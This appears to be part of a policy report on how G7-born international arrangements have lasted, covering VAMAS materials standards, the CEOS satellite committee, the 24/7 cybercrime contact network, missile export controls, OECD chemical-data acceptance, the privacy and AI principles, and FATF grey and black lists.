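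Under the draft, each member would carry out part of a larger project and in return get access to all the results. Members could choose which projects to join. No money would pass between countries unless those concerned arranged it, and the work would depend on the funds and staff each had available. The agreement would run for five years, members could extend it, and any member could leave with six months' notice. The Commission told the Council of the European Communities, which had to authorise the signing, that it involved no legal obligations or additional spending.

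This looks like a very weak commitment, but it made the project easy to join and renew. The Commission's request also suggests how the memorandum could ease European funding, an effect MRS later predicted without explaining. The Community already had research programmes on measurement and raw materials, with budgets running to 1987 and 1985 respectively, and planned to contribute some of their results. Officials could therefore count existing work towards an agreed international project without having to win a new budget. Taking part through these programmes would also bring in Community countries that did not attend the summits.

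The memorandum replaced the working group, which had reported to heads of government, with a steering committee that would report every year to all the parties. Governments would appoint the committee's delegates, and it could set up technical groups and take up new proposals without going back to the leaders. Either the United Kingdom or the United States would provide the secretariat. Members have since renewed the arrangement. A VAMAS memorandum dates from 1997, and in 2001 Freiman and Early, in *VAMAS*, called the project "self-sustaining" through its memoranda.

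### Who pays

MRS put the project's cost in 1986 at about 2 million dollars a year. Because the memorandum provided for no common fund, this was presumably the combined value of work in national laboratories. A comparable figure would be hard to calculate today because the money is spread across so many institutions' budgets.

Participants still pay for their own work, and the only condition for qualified laboratories, including those in countries outside VAMAS, is active involvement, according to Freiman and Early. Quinn (1999), in *VARMAS After Twelve*, found it remarkable that as many as 35 laboratories had joined some of the ceramics comparisons although the projects were unfunded and participation was voluntary. The XPS study's acknowledgements, for example, mention support from outside VAMAS: a grant from the US National Institutes of Health, a laboratory that the US Department of Energy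 runs for outside users, and a British research council grant that paid for an instrument.

VAMAS has no central budget that a single government could cut, which protects it from one common cause of failure. For the same reason, it can't pay for a comparison that no participant's employer wants. Members tend to choose subjects that already matter to their own laboratories, which may help to explain why the work continues.

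### Four decades of working areas

VAMAS has closed most of the working areas it has opened. It had eleven in 1986 and nineteen in 2001, and NIMS's *Research Activities* lists 45 since the beginning. The numbering has now reached 46, the area on semiconductors. NIMS lists only sixteen current areas, and thirteen reported to the steering committee in September 2025. Those thirteen included two of the first eleven, surface chemical analysis and polymer composites, as well as superconductivity under a newer number. Subjects added since 1986 include graphene and microplastics.

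A technical area can close after doing useful work. The ceramics area does not appear on the current list, but *VAMAS Technical Working Area #3*, by Quinn and Begley, reports that it conducted 12 projects and 12,000 experiments over 12 years. Quinn credits it with contributions to many national and international standards, and its projects led to three reference materials. The steering committee decides each year which areas to end and which to start, so the project has been able to drop finished subjects without threatening its own existence.

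The best available count of results dates from 2001, when Freiman and Early wrote that VAMAS had "facilitated" more than 60 draft or adopted standards, including national and regional ones. Freiman chaired the steering committee at the time, and "facilitated" can cover anything from supplying the whole method to supplying some of the data. BMTA and NIMS both report more than 500 participants and more than 80 projects, but BMTA counts 39 working areas and NIMS 45. Apparently somebody updated only the number of working areas, so the totals for participants and projects are probably higher now.

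By the ten-year test, VAMAS is clearly active. Its steering committee held its 50th meeting at NPL from 15 to 19 September 2025, and about 30 people attended in person. Most of the week was spent on reports from working areas and countries and a workshop on materials that are critical for industry. Nishijima reports that the committee has met every year since June 1983, and it met online in 2020 because of the pandemic. In July 2026, a Japanese group on Raman spectroscopy, a way of identifying materials from scattered light, held its 29th meeting at an office of the instrument maker HORIBA, according to NIMS's *Report on the 29th Meeting of the VAMAS TWA42 Domestic Subcommittee* (2026). VAMAS's *Advanced Materials Metrology for Next-Generation Technologies* (2026) announced a workshop on 2 September for the 51st steering committee in Taiwan, with quantum materials on the programme.

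### China, Russia and the question of membership

NIMS's *Steering Committee and Liaison Representatives* now lists sixteen members: the eight original parties to the memorandum, plus Australia, Brazil, China, India, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan (as "Chinese Taipei"). ISO, IEC and two regional associations of measurement institutes take part as liaison organisations.

Under the 1984 draft, a new country could join only if the existing parties agreed unanimously. In practice, candidates have first attended as observers. China first came to the steering committee in 2009 and was an observer until it became a member in 2013. Russia asked to join in 2011 and attended a meeting, but the members eventually refused, for reasons Nishijima doesn't give. In 2025 Thailand, which also wants to join, sent two representatives, and the committee made it an observer for the time being.

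These decisions did not follow summit politics. Russia belonged to the G8 in 2011, but the project turned it down. China has never belonged to the group, but by 2025 the National Institute of Metrology in Beijing was co-reporting on the graphene area with NPL, and its representative described very active standards work in China. The long observer period may have let the members see what China's laboratories could contribute before they committed themselves, though there is only one completed case.

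### Weak points

Despite its broad membership, VAMAS depends heavily on two laboratories, NPL and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), successor to the National Bureau of Standards. They share the chair and secretariat in alternating three-year terms, according to NIST's *Versailles Project on Advanced Materials and Standards* (2022). At the 2025 meeting, people from the two laboratories also reported on eight of the thirteen working areas, one of them jointly with China. VAMAS has no separate host body with its own accounts. If either laboratory dropped the work, the other members would have to find a new secretariat and new leaders for several areas.

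The project also depends on individuals. Victoria Coleman, who reported for Australia in 2025, named this as a problem, along with persuading researchers that standards matter, securing research money and finding staff. Nishijima thought Japan had exactly the same difficulties. Nishijima's three roles at the meeting, as national delegate, chair of the superconductivity area and substitute for the chair of another, illustrate them. Japan's main representative is a materials research institute, whereas most other members send measurement institutes, for which standards are part of the job. That difference probably matters a good deal, because a researcher judged mainly on discoveries has less reason to spend months on a comparison that may only confirm a test method.

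Other organisations work in the same field as VAMAS. It has an agreement with the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), and BIPM's *Liaison* describes their joint work on tracing measurements of materials back to the international system of units. However, *Nanoscale reference and test materials for the validation of characterization methods* (Abram, Tavernaro and colleagues, 2025) found overlap and duplication among the bodies that write standards for nanomaterials.

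A standard has an effect only if laboratories adopt it, and nothing in VAMAS obliges them to. Caputo, Favre and colleagues (2024) report in *Toward an international standardisation roadmap for nanomedicine* that people in that field are very often unaware of existing standards and reference documents. ISO can also take two to four years to finish a standard after accepting a proposal, and laboratories may have settled on their own methods by then. This evidence comes from one field, and older industries may do better. But the counts of standards and working areas don't show how many laboratories use the results, or whether the results have increased trade in advanced materials, which was the leaders' reason for supporting the project.

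## Coordination through national agencies: satellites, cybercrime contacts and missile exports

Some agreements between governments have lasted because they gave a small joint task to agencies that already had staff, a budget and legal powers. Space agencies coordinate their satellites, police units answer urgent requests from foreign investigators, and licensing offices check exports against a common list of missile technology. Because the agencies do this as part of their normal work, no new organisation needs funding, and the task can continue after the ministers who agreed to it leave office. But such an agreement achieves only what each agency is able and willing to do.

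### The satellite committee

The Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), which came out of the Versailles working group, coordinates civil satellites that observe the Earth. In the early 1980s two smaller groups did part of this work, one for satellites observing land and one for those observing the oceans. But many satellites are useful for both, and agencies that planned their missions separately ended up with different data formats and calibration standards, which made it harder to combine data from different satellites.

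The fullest account of the committee's founding is Lisa Shaffer's 1994 speech to its members, *The First Ten Years of CEOS*. In 1984 Shaffer worked at NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, and helped draft the committee's terms of reference. According to her, John McElroy, who ran NOAA's satellite service, and another official, Jennifer Clapp, developed the text on coordinating remote sensing and worked to have the summit adopt it. NOAA then called a meeting, chaired by McElroy, at which the agencies merged and expanded the two existing groups. They also replaced the planned name, International Earth Observation Satellite Committee, with one whose initials people could pronounce.

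So the officials who wanted the committee wrote its mandate, obtained the leaders' approval and carried it out themselves. A communiqué instead gives the impression that leaders decide and officials follow.

Shaffer says the summit endorsed the text in 1984 but places the declaration at Williamsburg, which hosted the 1983 summit. The 1984 summit was in London. Neither the G7's *Declaration on Economic Recovery* (1983) from Williamsburg nor the G7 (1984) declaration from London mentions satellites, so the satellite text was presumably in the working group's papers. The CEOS background page says a panel of remote sensing experts under the working group led to the creation of CEOS in September 1984, three months after the London summit. The endorsement more likely happened in London, though drafting may have begun before Williamsburg, since remote sensing was already on the group's list in January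 1983.

The committee's early goals were small. Shaffer recalled that the main one was for the American Landsat and French SPOT satellites to transmit data on the same frequency, so that ground stations could receive both with the same dishes. The committee then worked on common data formats and calibration. An agency could do all of this without changing which satellites it built, and the benefits to its users were easy to see.

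NASA was "rather lukewarm" about CEOS in 1984, but by 1993 a departing NASA official was advising a successor that it was the one international meeting to attend. Shaffer was speaking at an anniversary and worked for NASA by then, so her praise of the committee is weaker evidence than her admission that NASA had doubts. She also recalled that a representative of an international research programme complained that five minutes on the agenda was not worth a trip to Brazil, and that the committee responded by giving such organisations a formal role.

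### Who keeps the committee going

Member agencies staff CEOS. Six American, European and Japanese bodies maintain its secretariat, which meets monthly, and a different agency takes the chair each year, according to the governance document of CEOS (2026). The members created a full-time executive officer post in 2006. The European Space Agency and the French space agency paid for it at first, and NOAA was paying by 2014, according to the CEOS handbook. The post survived this change of funder, which is harder to arrange when one host supplies everything.

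CEOS began with eight agencies, including those of Brazil and India, which have never belonged to the G7. In 2004 it had 44 members and other participants (Faundeen, Petiteville and Fisher, 2004, *Global environmental databases from CEOS agencies*). By August 2026 its governance document listed 34 members and 32 associates. Four of the members are Chinese, two are Russian and one is Ukrainian. The Russian and Ukrainian members were still listed twelve years after the other leaders excluded Russia from the G8, though the list doesn't show how active they are.

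CEOS clearly passes the ten-year test, and its early subjects are still on the agenda. It has permanent working groups on calibration and on information systems, and nine "virtual constellations", in which agencies coordinate satellites that measure the same thing, such as rainfall or sea surface temperature. In May 2026 CEOS listed its current work as including a second edition of a handbook on making data from different providers compatible, and a programme for data that users can analyse without further processing. It had also approved a new constellation for biodiversity. JAXA's *39th CEOS Plenary* (2026) describes members discussing all three at their meeting in Bath, in the United Kingdom. Australia, which holds the chair for 2026, planned the next meeting for Hobart in November.

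CEOS remains voluntary. Members that endorse a document declare only that they intend to use their best efforts to carry it out, and any agency can stay out of an activity that doesn't interest it. In 1994 Shaffer thought CEOS might one day prepare the way for legally binding arrangements, or might never go beyond best efforts. Thirty-two years later it still describes itself as a best-effort organisation. According to the handbook, agencies' own needs and schedules will continue to dominate. It is therefore hard to say how many satellites would have had different orbits or instruments without CEOS.

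CEOS also sets time limits for its temporary teams. They get two years, with a possible one-year extension, and CEOS expects to close them or make them permanent within that time. All ten teams on its list have ended, although five ran for five years or more. The most recent, on coasts, became a permanent constellation.

### A contact for every country, day and night

The Group of Eight's network for computer crime requires even less of its members. In 1997 the G8's justice and interior ministers, not the leaders, agreed that each country should name a contact whom foreign investigators could reach at any hour. Dougherty's *G7 24/7 Cybercrime Network*, a US Justice Department presentation, dates the ministers' meeting to December. The Council of Europe's *The functioning of 24/7 points of contact for cybercrime* (2009) dates it to November and the start of the network to March 1998.

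The problem was speed. Internet providers may delete the records that link an attack to a person long before a formal request for evidence arrives from abroad. The network separates the urgent step, preserving the data, from the slow one, handing it over. A request travels as follows:

1. An investigator traces an attack to a computer in another country and asks the contact point at home for help.
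2. If the contact point agrees that the case is suitable, it contacts its foreign counterpart. The request identifies the case, the data and, if possible, whoever holds the data.
3. The counterpart asks or orders the provider to preserve the data. In some countries it first needs approval from a prosecutor or judge.
4. The provider keeps the data but does not yet disclose it.
5. The investigator's country sends a formal request for legal assistance. Once the authorities in the other country approve it, they collect the data and send it.

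Norway told the Council of Europe that it could have data preserved in one to three hours, whereas a formal request usually took six months or more. Dougherty quotes an old description of this pattern as a "fast freeze and a slow thaw". Some countries never sent the formal request, which annoyed the contact points that had asked providers to keep the data.

The network's designers deliberately set only four conditions for countries: the contact must be available at all times, speak basic English, have basic technical skills and know the country's laws. Schwarz (2007) emphasised in slides about the network that members needed no big office and promised only immediate availability, with "no promise of assistance".

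Governments mostly gave the role of cybercrime contact point to existing units. Of the 61 contact points the Council of Europe counted, 53 were police bodies, six were prosecution services and two combined both functions. The Council concluded that an existing body with power to investigate computer crime needed no new law to take on the role, and little equipment beyond telephones and email. It recommended naming a few people within a specialised office. A country that relied on one or two individuals could lose its link when they changed jobs, and countries that listed only an anonymous office seemed to participate less.

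### From a G8 habit to a treaty duty

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2001 and entered into force in 2004, created a network modelled on this one. Article 35 obliges every party to designate a contact point available around the clock and to give it trained and equipped staff. Eurojust's *24/7 Points of Contact under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention* (2024) describes this as the only such network whose members are legally obliged to provide the service. The treaty's secretariat tests twice a year whether the contacts answer and whether their details are correct.

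The convention also requires parties to create a legal power to preserve data quickly, which a list of telephone numbers could not provide. In 2009 more than half the countries in the directory had no national law for this, so their contact points could take a call but do little about it. An AI institute could likewise do little with a foreign warning about a model it had no right to examine. The Council of Europe found that some parties, particularly in south-eastern Europe, had joined the convention without creating the power.

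The older network had 40 members in 2004, according to the US Justice Department page *G8 Background*, and 70 countries by about 2014. The Council of Europe's *24/7 Network* now lists 81 members under the treaty. They held their ninth annual meeting in The Hague in October 2025. India, Russia and South Korea had contact points in the combined directory in 2008 but are not among the 81, so the treaty has not simply replaced the G7 directory.

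Use of the network was very uneven at first. Fourteen contact points reported sending about 540 requests and receiving about 480 between January 2007 and October 2008. The United States accounted for more than 80 percent of those sent and more than half of those received, while most of the others handled fewer than ten a year. One office didn't know that its government had named it as the contact point. American figures suggest that foreign demand then grew. The United States received about 11 requests a month in 2007–08 and more than 50 a month in early 2014, though its own requests to other countries fell from about 20 a month to about 13. According to Eurojust, a third of police officers surveyed in the European Union in 2023 said their department used the network, and 40 percent did not know whether it did.

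### The missile control list

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement under which governments restrict exports of missiles, large drones and the technology for making them. The United States imposed its own controls in 1982 and then negotiated with the other G7 countries until 1987. The regime now has 35 members, and since 1993 it has covered missiles that can carry chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*.

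Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime share a list and a set of guidelines, and each applies them through its own export licences. When a company wants to sell a rocket abroad, its government's licensing office checks whether the rocket can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. If so, the rocket belongs to Category I, the most sensitive part of the list, and the office should start from a "strong presumption to deny" the sale, whatever the buyer wants the rocket for. The government may approve such a sale on rare occasions, but it may not approve the export of a factory for making these systems. It has more freedom over Category II, which includes less sensitive items and goods with civilian uses. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* sets out these rules.

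The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has no secretariat, and no central office reviews its members' export licensing decisions. The French foreign ministry distributes the regime's papers, officials meet in Paris every month, and a different member chairs a plenary each year. Members exchange information about relevant export licences, so a government can learn how others have handled similar applications.

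Some governments outside the regime have accepted its rules. Members recognise Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as adherents, according to *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. China, also a non-member, agreed in 1992 to adhere to the rules. The United States has also used sanctions against China, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017), so it is difficult to tell how much the rules themselves have restrained Chinese sales.

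Supporters argue that the controls made missiles slower and more expensive to develop, which is plausible because a country that can't buy an engine has to build one or find an illicit supplier. But North Korea and Iran built long-range missiles anyway, and nobody knows how much sooner they would have succeeded without the controls.

Drones have exposed a different gap. Large military drones can exceed the Category I thresholds, so the rules treat them like missiles. Ford, then a senior State Department official, explained in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) that the United States tried to reform the regime's controls on some drones and then adopted a new national interpretation. Kimball reported in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (2020) that American weapons manufacturers had lobbied for years for easier sales.

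The United States went further on 15 September 2025, when it announced that it would review drone exports the way it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft, which the regime doesn't cover. An American official told Reuters that the change would stop the country from ceding the market to Turkey and China, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. The other 34 members had no authority under the regime to overrule this reading. The regime still exists, but its most influential member now applies one of its main rules less strictly. Because each member licenses its own exports, the regime has survived without a host body, but one government can also loosen the rules alone.

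### Would the agencies have cooperated anyway?

The objection that these agencies did not need a summit is strongest for missiles. *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier 1995), a first-hand account by a former US Defense Department official, describes a negotiation among government officials from 1982 to 1987. The leaders' economic declarations of 1983 and 1984 do not mention missile exports. The G7 was a convenient group of countries, but the United States had a policy and a reason to seek partners before the negotiation began.

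For satellites, the objection is only partly right. Agencies were already coordinating, and the officials who wanted a broader committee would probably have kept trying without the leaders. But the land and ocean groups were separate until 1984, and NASA, which had the most to contribute, wasn't enthusiastic. A text approved by the summit gave NOAA a reason to call the meeting and made it awkward for other agencies to refuse. The summit probably brought the merger forward and may have made it broader. Shaffer's account is the main evidence for this, and no opponent of the plan has left a comparable one.

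The contact network is a practical test of the objection, because police already had Interpol. France handled about ten requests a year through its contact point and more than 220 on computer crime through Interpol, so most cooperation there evidently did not depend on the G8. But the network was meant only for urgent cases, which partly explains its low numbers. No single agency could have made it useful, since a contact point is of little use until other countries have one. Ministers solved this for the first eight countries by making the same promise at the same meeting, and each country that joined later gained more contacts. The G8 therefore probably made more difference here than it did to missile controls, even though ministers made the decision and not the leaders.

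Support from existing agencies does not guarantee that a summit initiative will survive either. The Versailles project on fast breeder reactors had strong nuclear agencies behind it, but the reactors never became economic. Satellite operators, by contrast, still need compatible data, and police still need evidence from abroad, whoever is in office.

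## Rules and peer review: chemical testing, privacy and money laundering

When the United States loosened its reading of the missile rules in 2025, the other members had no procedure for challenging it. Some other international arrangements let members review one another, though the consequences of a bad result vary widely. The OECD has a binding Decision on chemical safety tests and non-binding Recommendations on privacy and AI. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no binding rules, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

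| Rules | Legal force | Who checks | If a government falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual Acceptance of Data, 1981 | Binding OECD Decision | Inspectors from other countries | Discussion at the OECD, no fines |
| Privacy Guidelines, 1980, and AI Principles, 2019 | OECD Recommendations | Mostly the governments themselves | Nothing formal |
| FATF Recommendations, 1990 | Not binding | Assessors from other countries | A public list, and possibly wary banks |

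All of these rules are still in use, and only the AI Principles are too young for the ten-year test. A commitment can evidently survive without legal force. Whether governments keep acting on it seems to depend more on who benefits and who monitors compliance than on whether it is binding.

### A chemical test report abroad

The OECD began its work on chemical safety in 1971 with individual substances such as mercury. By the mid-1970s thousands of new products were reaching the market every year, and members decided they needed common tests. Without them, a company selling in several countries might have to repeat its experiments for each regulator. The tests for one new pesticide cost about 21.5 million euros, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*.

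The solution was Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD), under which governments accept safety data from one another's laboratories. The OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data* explains that the 1981 Decision requires governments to accept data from a laboratory in another member country if it was produced under the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice, but only recommends that they use the same guidelines for their own testing. Good laboratory practice covers how a laboratory plans, records and archives a study, so that an inspector can reconstruct what happened. These rules date from the 1970s, when American inspectors found careless and even invented records in safety studies.

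Suppose a laboratory in India tests a new pesticide on rats for a company that wants to sell it in Canada. The laboratory follows the OECD guideline for that test, and the Indian monitoring authority inspects the laboratory. The company sends the report to the Canadian regulator, which cannot demand a new test just because the work was done in India. If the regulator has good reason to doubt the laboratory, it can ask the Indian authority about the laboratory's record. The Decision covers only the test data, so the regulator still decides whether the pesticide is safe enough to sell.

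If Canada still rejects the report, the company can notify the OECD secretariat. Companies can also describe inconsistencies between countries on a protected website, and a working party of officials reviews the comments and suggests what to do. The OECD has no court to enforce the Decision. Its main safeguard is peer review of the inspectors. Every ten years, a team from other countries visits each national monitoring programme, and the working party discusses the team's findings and agrees on a report. This lets a Canadian official rely on an Indian inspection without travelling to India.

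### What the system saves

The OECD's current estimate, in *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019), puts the net gain to governments and industry at more than 309 million euros a year, with costs of about 8 million. The figure covers the OECD's whole chemical safety programme, of which MAD is the core.

To calculate it, the OECD surveyed governments and three industries in April 2018 and compared the present system with an imagined one in which each country had developed slightly different tests. From the companies' answers, it estimated that under the imagined system a second country would reject 35 percent of foreign data on pesticides and biocides (products such as disinfectants) and 30 percent on industrial chemicals. Companies would have to repeat the rejected tests.

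Pesticides account for about two-thirds of the savings. Governments reported about eleven new ones a year, and companies sold each in 3.5 world regions on average, or 2.5 beyond the first. The saving is therefore

11 pesticides × €21.5 million × 35% × 2.5 regions ≈ €207 million

The OECD considers the rejection rates conservative, because regulators would be unlikely to accept so much data obtained by other methods. But the answers came from companies that benefit from the system, and the estimated saving is proportional to the rejection rate. At half the rate, the pesticide saving would be about 103 million euros, still many times the programme's cost. The conclusion that MAD pays for itself is therefore much more certain than the exact saving.

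The OECD's previous estimate, in 2010, was 177 million euros, and part of the increase since then comes from wider coverage. Biocides, which the earlier study left out, account for 61 million euros of the increase, and an additional half-region for pesticides accounts for another 41 million. The total still excludes the benefits for medicines and the sales that companies would lose through delays. Industry sources thought that avoiding delays might be worth about as much as avoiding repeat tests.

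### Why the chemicals rules have lasted

MAD clearly passes the ten-year test, and its binding form probably helped. Most countries copied the test guidelines and laboratory principles into their own regulations with few changes, so a new minister would apply the 1981 Decision even without knowing about it, and would have to change national rules to stop. Reciprocity helps too, since a government that refuses foreign reports risks having other governments refuse reports from its own laboratories.

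Unlike most summit initiatives, the system also has an industry lobby that would object if it were ended. Business at OECD, which represents companies at the OECD, cites the 309 million euros on its *Chemicals Committee* page as a reason the work matters.

Since 1997, countries outside the OECD have been able to join through a step-by-step procedure, by adopting the same methods and accepting the same obligations. In its case study, the OECD listed seven full participants: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. China, the world's largest chemicals producer, was not among them. The OECD saw the shift of production to non-members as a threat to its influence.

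Legal force did not guarantee funding, either. About 2.7 million of the secretariat's annual 4.5 million euros for the programme came from outside the OECD's regular budget. The OECD warned that relying on members' extra contributions could become a weakness when budgets are tight.

### The Privacy Guidelines

The OECD's Privacy Guidelines of 1980, an annex to a Recommendation, contain eight principles for handling personal data. For example, organisations should collect data by lawful and fair means, state what they want it for, and let people see and correct their own records. The Guidelines were not binding and had no inspectors. Governments wanted to protect privacy without blocking data flows between countries, an aim Japan took up again in its 2019 proposal at Davos.

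The principles entered national law because governments chose to copy them. Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 mentions the OECD Recommendation in its preamble, and the stated purpose of New Zealand's Privacy Act of 1993 was to protect privacy in general accordance with it. Courts and privacy commissioners could then enforce the principles, which the OECD had no power to do. The United States also endorsed the Guidelines, but more than forty years later it still had no general federal privacy law for companies.

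The OECD's influence on the world's privacy laws is hard to measure. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation, opened a binding convention with similar principles for signature in January 1981, and the European Union adopted its own directive in 1995, so European laws would probably look much the same without the OECD Guidelines. Australia and New Zealand are better evidence of OECD influence, because neither belonged to the Council of Europe or the European Union and both cited the OECD text in their laws.

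The OECD first revised the Guidelines in 2013, 33 years after adopting them. This suggests that broad principles can last with little revision, at least when national authorities apply them every day.

### The AI Principles and their monitoring

The AI Principles, a Recommendation of May 2019, follow the same model. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that all 36 OECD members at the time and six other countries signed up at the start. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) reported that ten non-members, including Saudi Arabia, had joined by June 2025. With the 38 current members, that makes 48 countries.

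The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for everyone who develops or operates AI, such as transparency, safety and accountability, and five recommendations for governments, such as investing in research and preparing workers for change. In November 2023, OECD members changed the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers systems that generate text and images. In May 2024, they added passages on misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability, and said that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

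The OECD revised its AI Principles twice in five years, but left its Privacy Guidelines unchanged for 33. One reason for the quick revisions is that members had asked its digital committee to report on the AI Principles within five years. After the next report, due by 2029, the committee has to report only every ten years, which is a long interval for a technology that changes this quickly.

Most of the monitoring relies on governments' own reports. Twice a year the OECD invites national contact points to enter their countries' AI policies in a database. In its first full report, the OECD (2024) counted 850 policy initiatives from the participating governments and the European Union, and 41 national AI strategies among the 46 countries that had then joined. In 2017 only a few countries had such a strategy. The OECD concluded that governments were carrying out the Principles.

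That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Governments had many reasons to write AI strategies after 2017, and a strategy may fit a broad principle without having been influenced by it. The OECD also sent its members' delegates a questionnaire in December 2023, but one chart of the answers is based on only seventeen replies. Some governments reported that their main difficulty was turning such general principles into practical measures. Some also wanted the OECD to set up better ways to monitor progress, including by comparing countries.

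The OECD's definition of an AI system is firmer evidence of influence, because the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted its updated wording. As with privacy, the voluntary text had the most effect where other bodies put it into binding law.

The OECD (2026) has since published an index to track how countries are implementing the Recommendation. It combines 28 indicators and makes it easier to compare member countries than the policy database did. But the index covers only the five policy recommendations for governments, not the five principles on how AI systems should behave. A country could score well on research and skills while its companies sold unsafe systems. A private foundation helped fund the work, so it is unclear whether the index will become a regular part of the OECD's monitoring. The OECD also hosts the reports that companies submit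 under the G7's AI code of conduct. The Global Partnership on AI bases its work on the Principles.

### A summit task force with public lists

The FATF is not a technology body, but no other summit task force has developed such thorough monitoring. Money laundering means passing the proceeds of crime through banks and businesses until they look legitimate. Bassi and Garavoglia listed it among the new global issues that reached the summits from 1989 onwards. At the Paris summit in July 1989, the leaders asked for a task force to study how to keep criminals from using banks to launder money and to report by April 1990.

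That request was much like the one to the Versailles working group, which also had to report within months. Unlike that group, the task force included countries outside the G7 from the start. There were eight, among them Switzerland and Luxembourg, whose participation mattered because both were major banking centres. The task force produced forty recommendations on time, including that governments make money laundering a crime and that banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions.

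The members renewed the FATF's mandate for fixed periods until 2019, when ministers made it open-ended. After the attacks of September 2001, they had also added terrorist financing to the mandate, and it is hard to know whether the FATF would have kept so much political support without that addition. It now has about 40 members, and more than 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its standards, most of them through nine regional bodies.

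In a mutual evaluation, officials from other countries study a government's laws and then visit to interview ministries, police and banks. They rate separately whether the laws meet each of the forty recommendations and how well the system works in practice on eleven goals, such as prosecuting launderers and confiscating their money. All members discuss the draft before the FATF publishes it.

A country with poor results usually gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't do enough, the FATF agrees an action plan with the government and may put the country on its list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. The FATF puts the most serious cases on its black list and calls on other governments to act.

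Monaco recently went through the whole process. It was put on the grey list in June 2024 (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026). By June 2026 the FATF had given its reforms preliminary approval, but assessors still had to check them on site (Tanti, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*, 2026). On 30 October the FATF removed Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo from the list. It kept Vietnam on the list and warned it about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026). The black list still consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

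National regulators pass these decisions on to banks. The US Treasury's financial crimes office told American institutions to consider the FATF's position on the listed countries when reviewing their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, published its *October 2026 FATF Statement* (2026) after the same meeting.

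### What happens to listed countries

Julia Morse, a political scientist, argues that the lists work because banks and investors use them to judge risk. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing in line with the FATF's standard sooner than other countries did. In the years studied, a country generally came up for review if it had failing marks on at least ten of sixteen key recommendations. The fixed threshold makes it less likely that the FATF picked countries that were about to reform anyway, though it can't exclude other differences between listed and unlisted countries.

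Estimates of the financial damage vary more. In the International Monetary Fund paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Kida and Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Using machine learning to choose among many possible control variables, they found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP after a country was put on the grey list.

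Collin, Cook and Soramäki found a smaller effect in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), which used records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions. Grey-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change. The researchers found only limited evidence of an effect on trade.

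These results can't be compared directly, because one study measured the value of investment and loans and the other counted payments. The payment records reflect banks' behavior more directly. The IMF estimate is also more likely to reflect other causes, because a country may be listed during a political or banking crisis that would have driven investors away anyway. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

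MAD attracts governments because it saves their companies money. Being listed by the FATF could cost them money, and even an uncertain loss can give a finance minister a reason to press for reform. The AI Principles create little of either incentive.

### Objections to the lists

The oldest objection concerns legitimacy. In June 2000 the FATF published its first list of "non-cooperative" countries and territories. None of the fifteen was a member, and many were small island states such as Nauru and Dominica. They had had no say in the standards the FATF used to judge them.

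The present system is fairer. Regional bodies take part in the evaluations, and FATF members can be listed too. Türkiye was on the grey list from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025. But no G7 country has ever been on the list, and there is some evidence that uniformly better controls are not the reason.

In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients checked who those clients were, as international standards required. Posing as consultants, they emailed over 3,700 such firms around the world more than 7,400 times. Nearly half the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents. Firms in tax havens obeyed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom. Many countries have tightened their rules on company ownership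 since the experiment, but in 2025 the United States exempted its domestic companies from its new ownership register.

The same experiment supports a second objection, that countries comply only on paper, because Morse's study measures laws, which are easier to pass than to enforce. The FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012. Yet 97 percent of the countries it had assessed received low or moderate ratings for how well banks and other businesses prevented money laundering in practice. The FATF could report this failure only because its members had agreed to rate results separately from laws. The OECD's monitoring of the AI Principles has no equivalent rating of results.

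The third objection is that banks impose most of the punishment. The FATF does not ask them to apply extra checks to every customer from a grey-listed country, but a bank that fears a fine may find it cheaper to drop such customers altogether. This hurts exporters, charities and families who receive money from relatives abroad, few of whom have any influence on their country's laws. Collin and colleagues noted that listed countries are poorer than average, so the people affected are often those least able to bear the loss.

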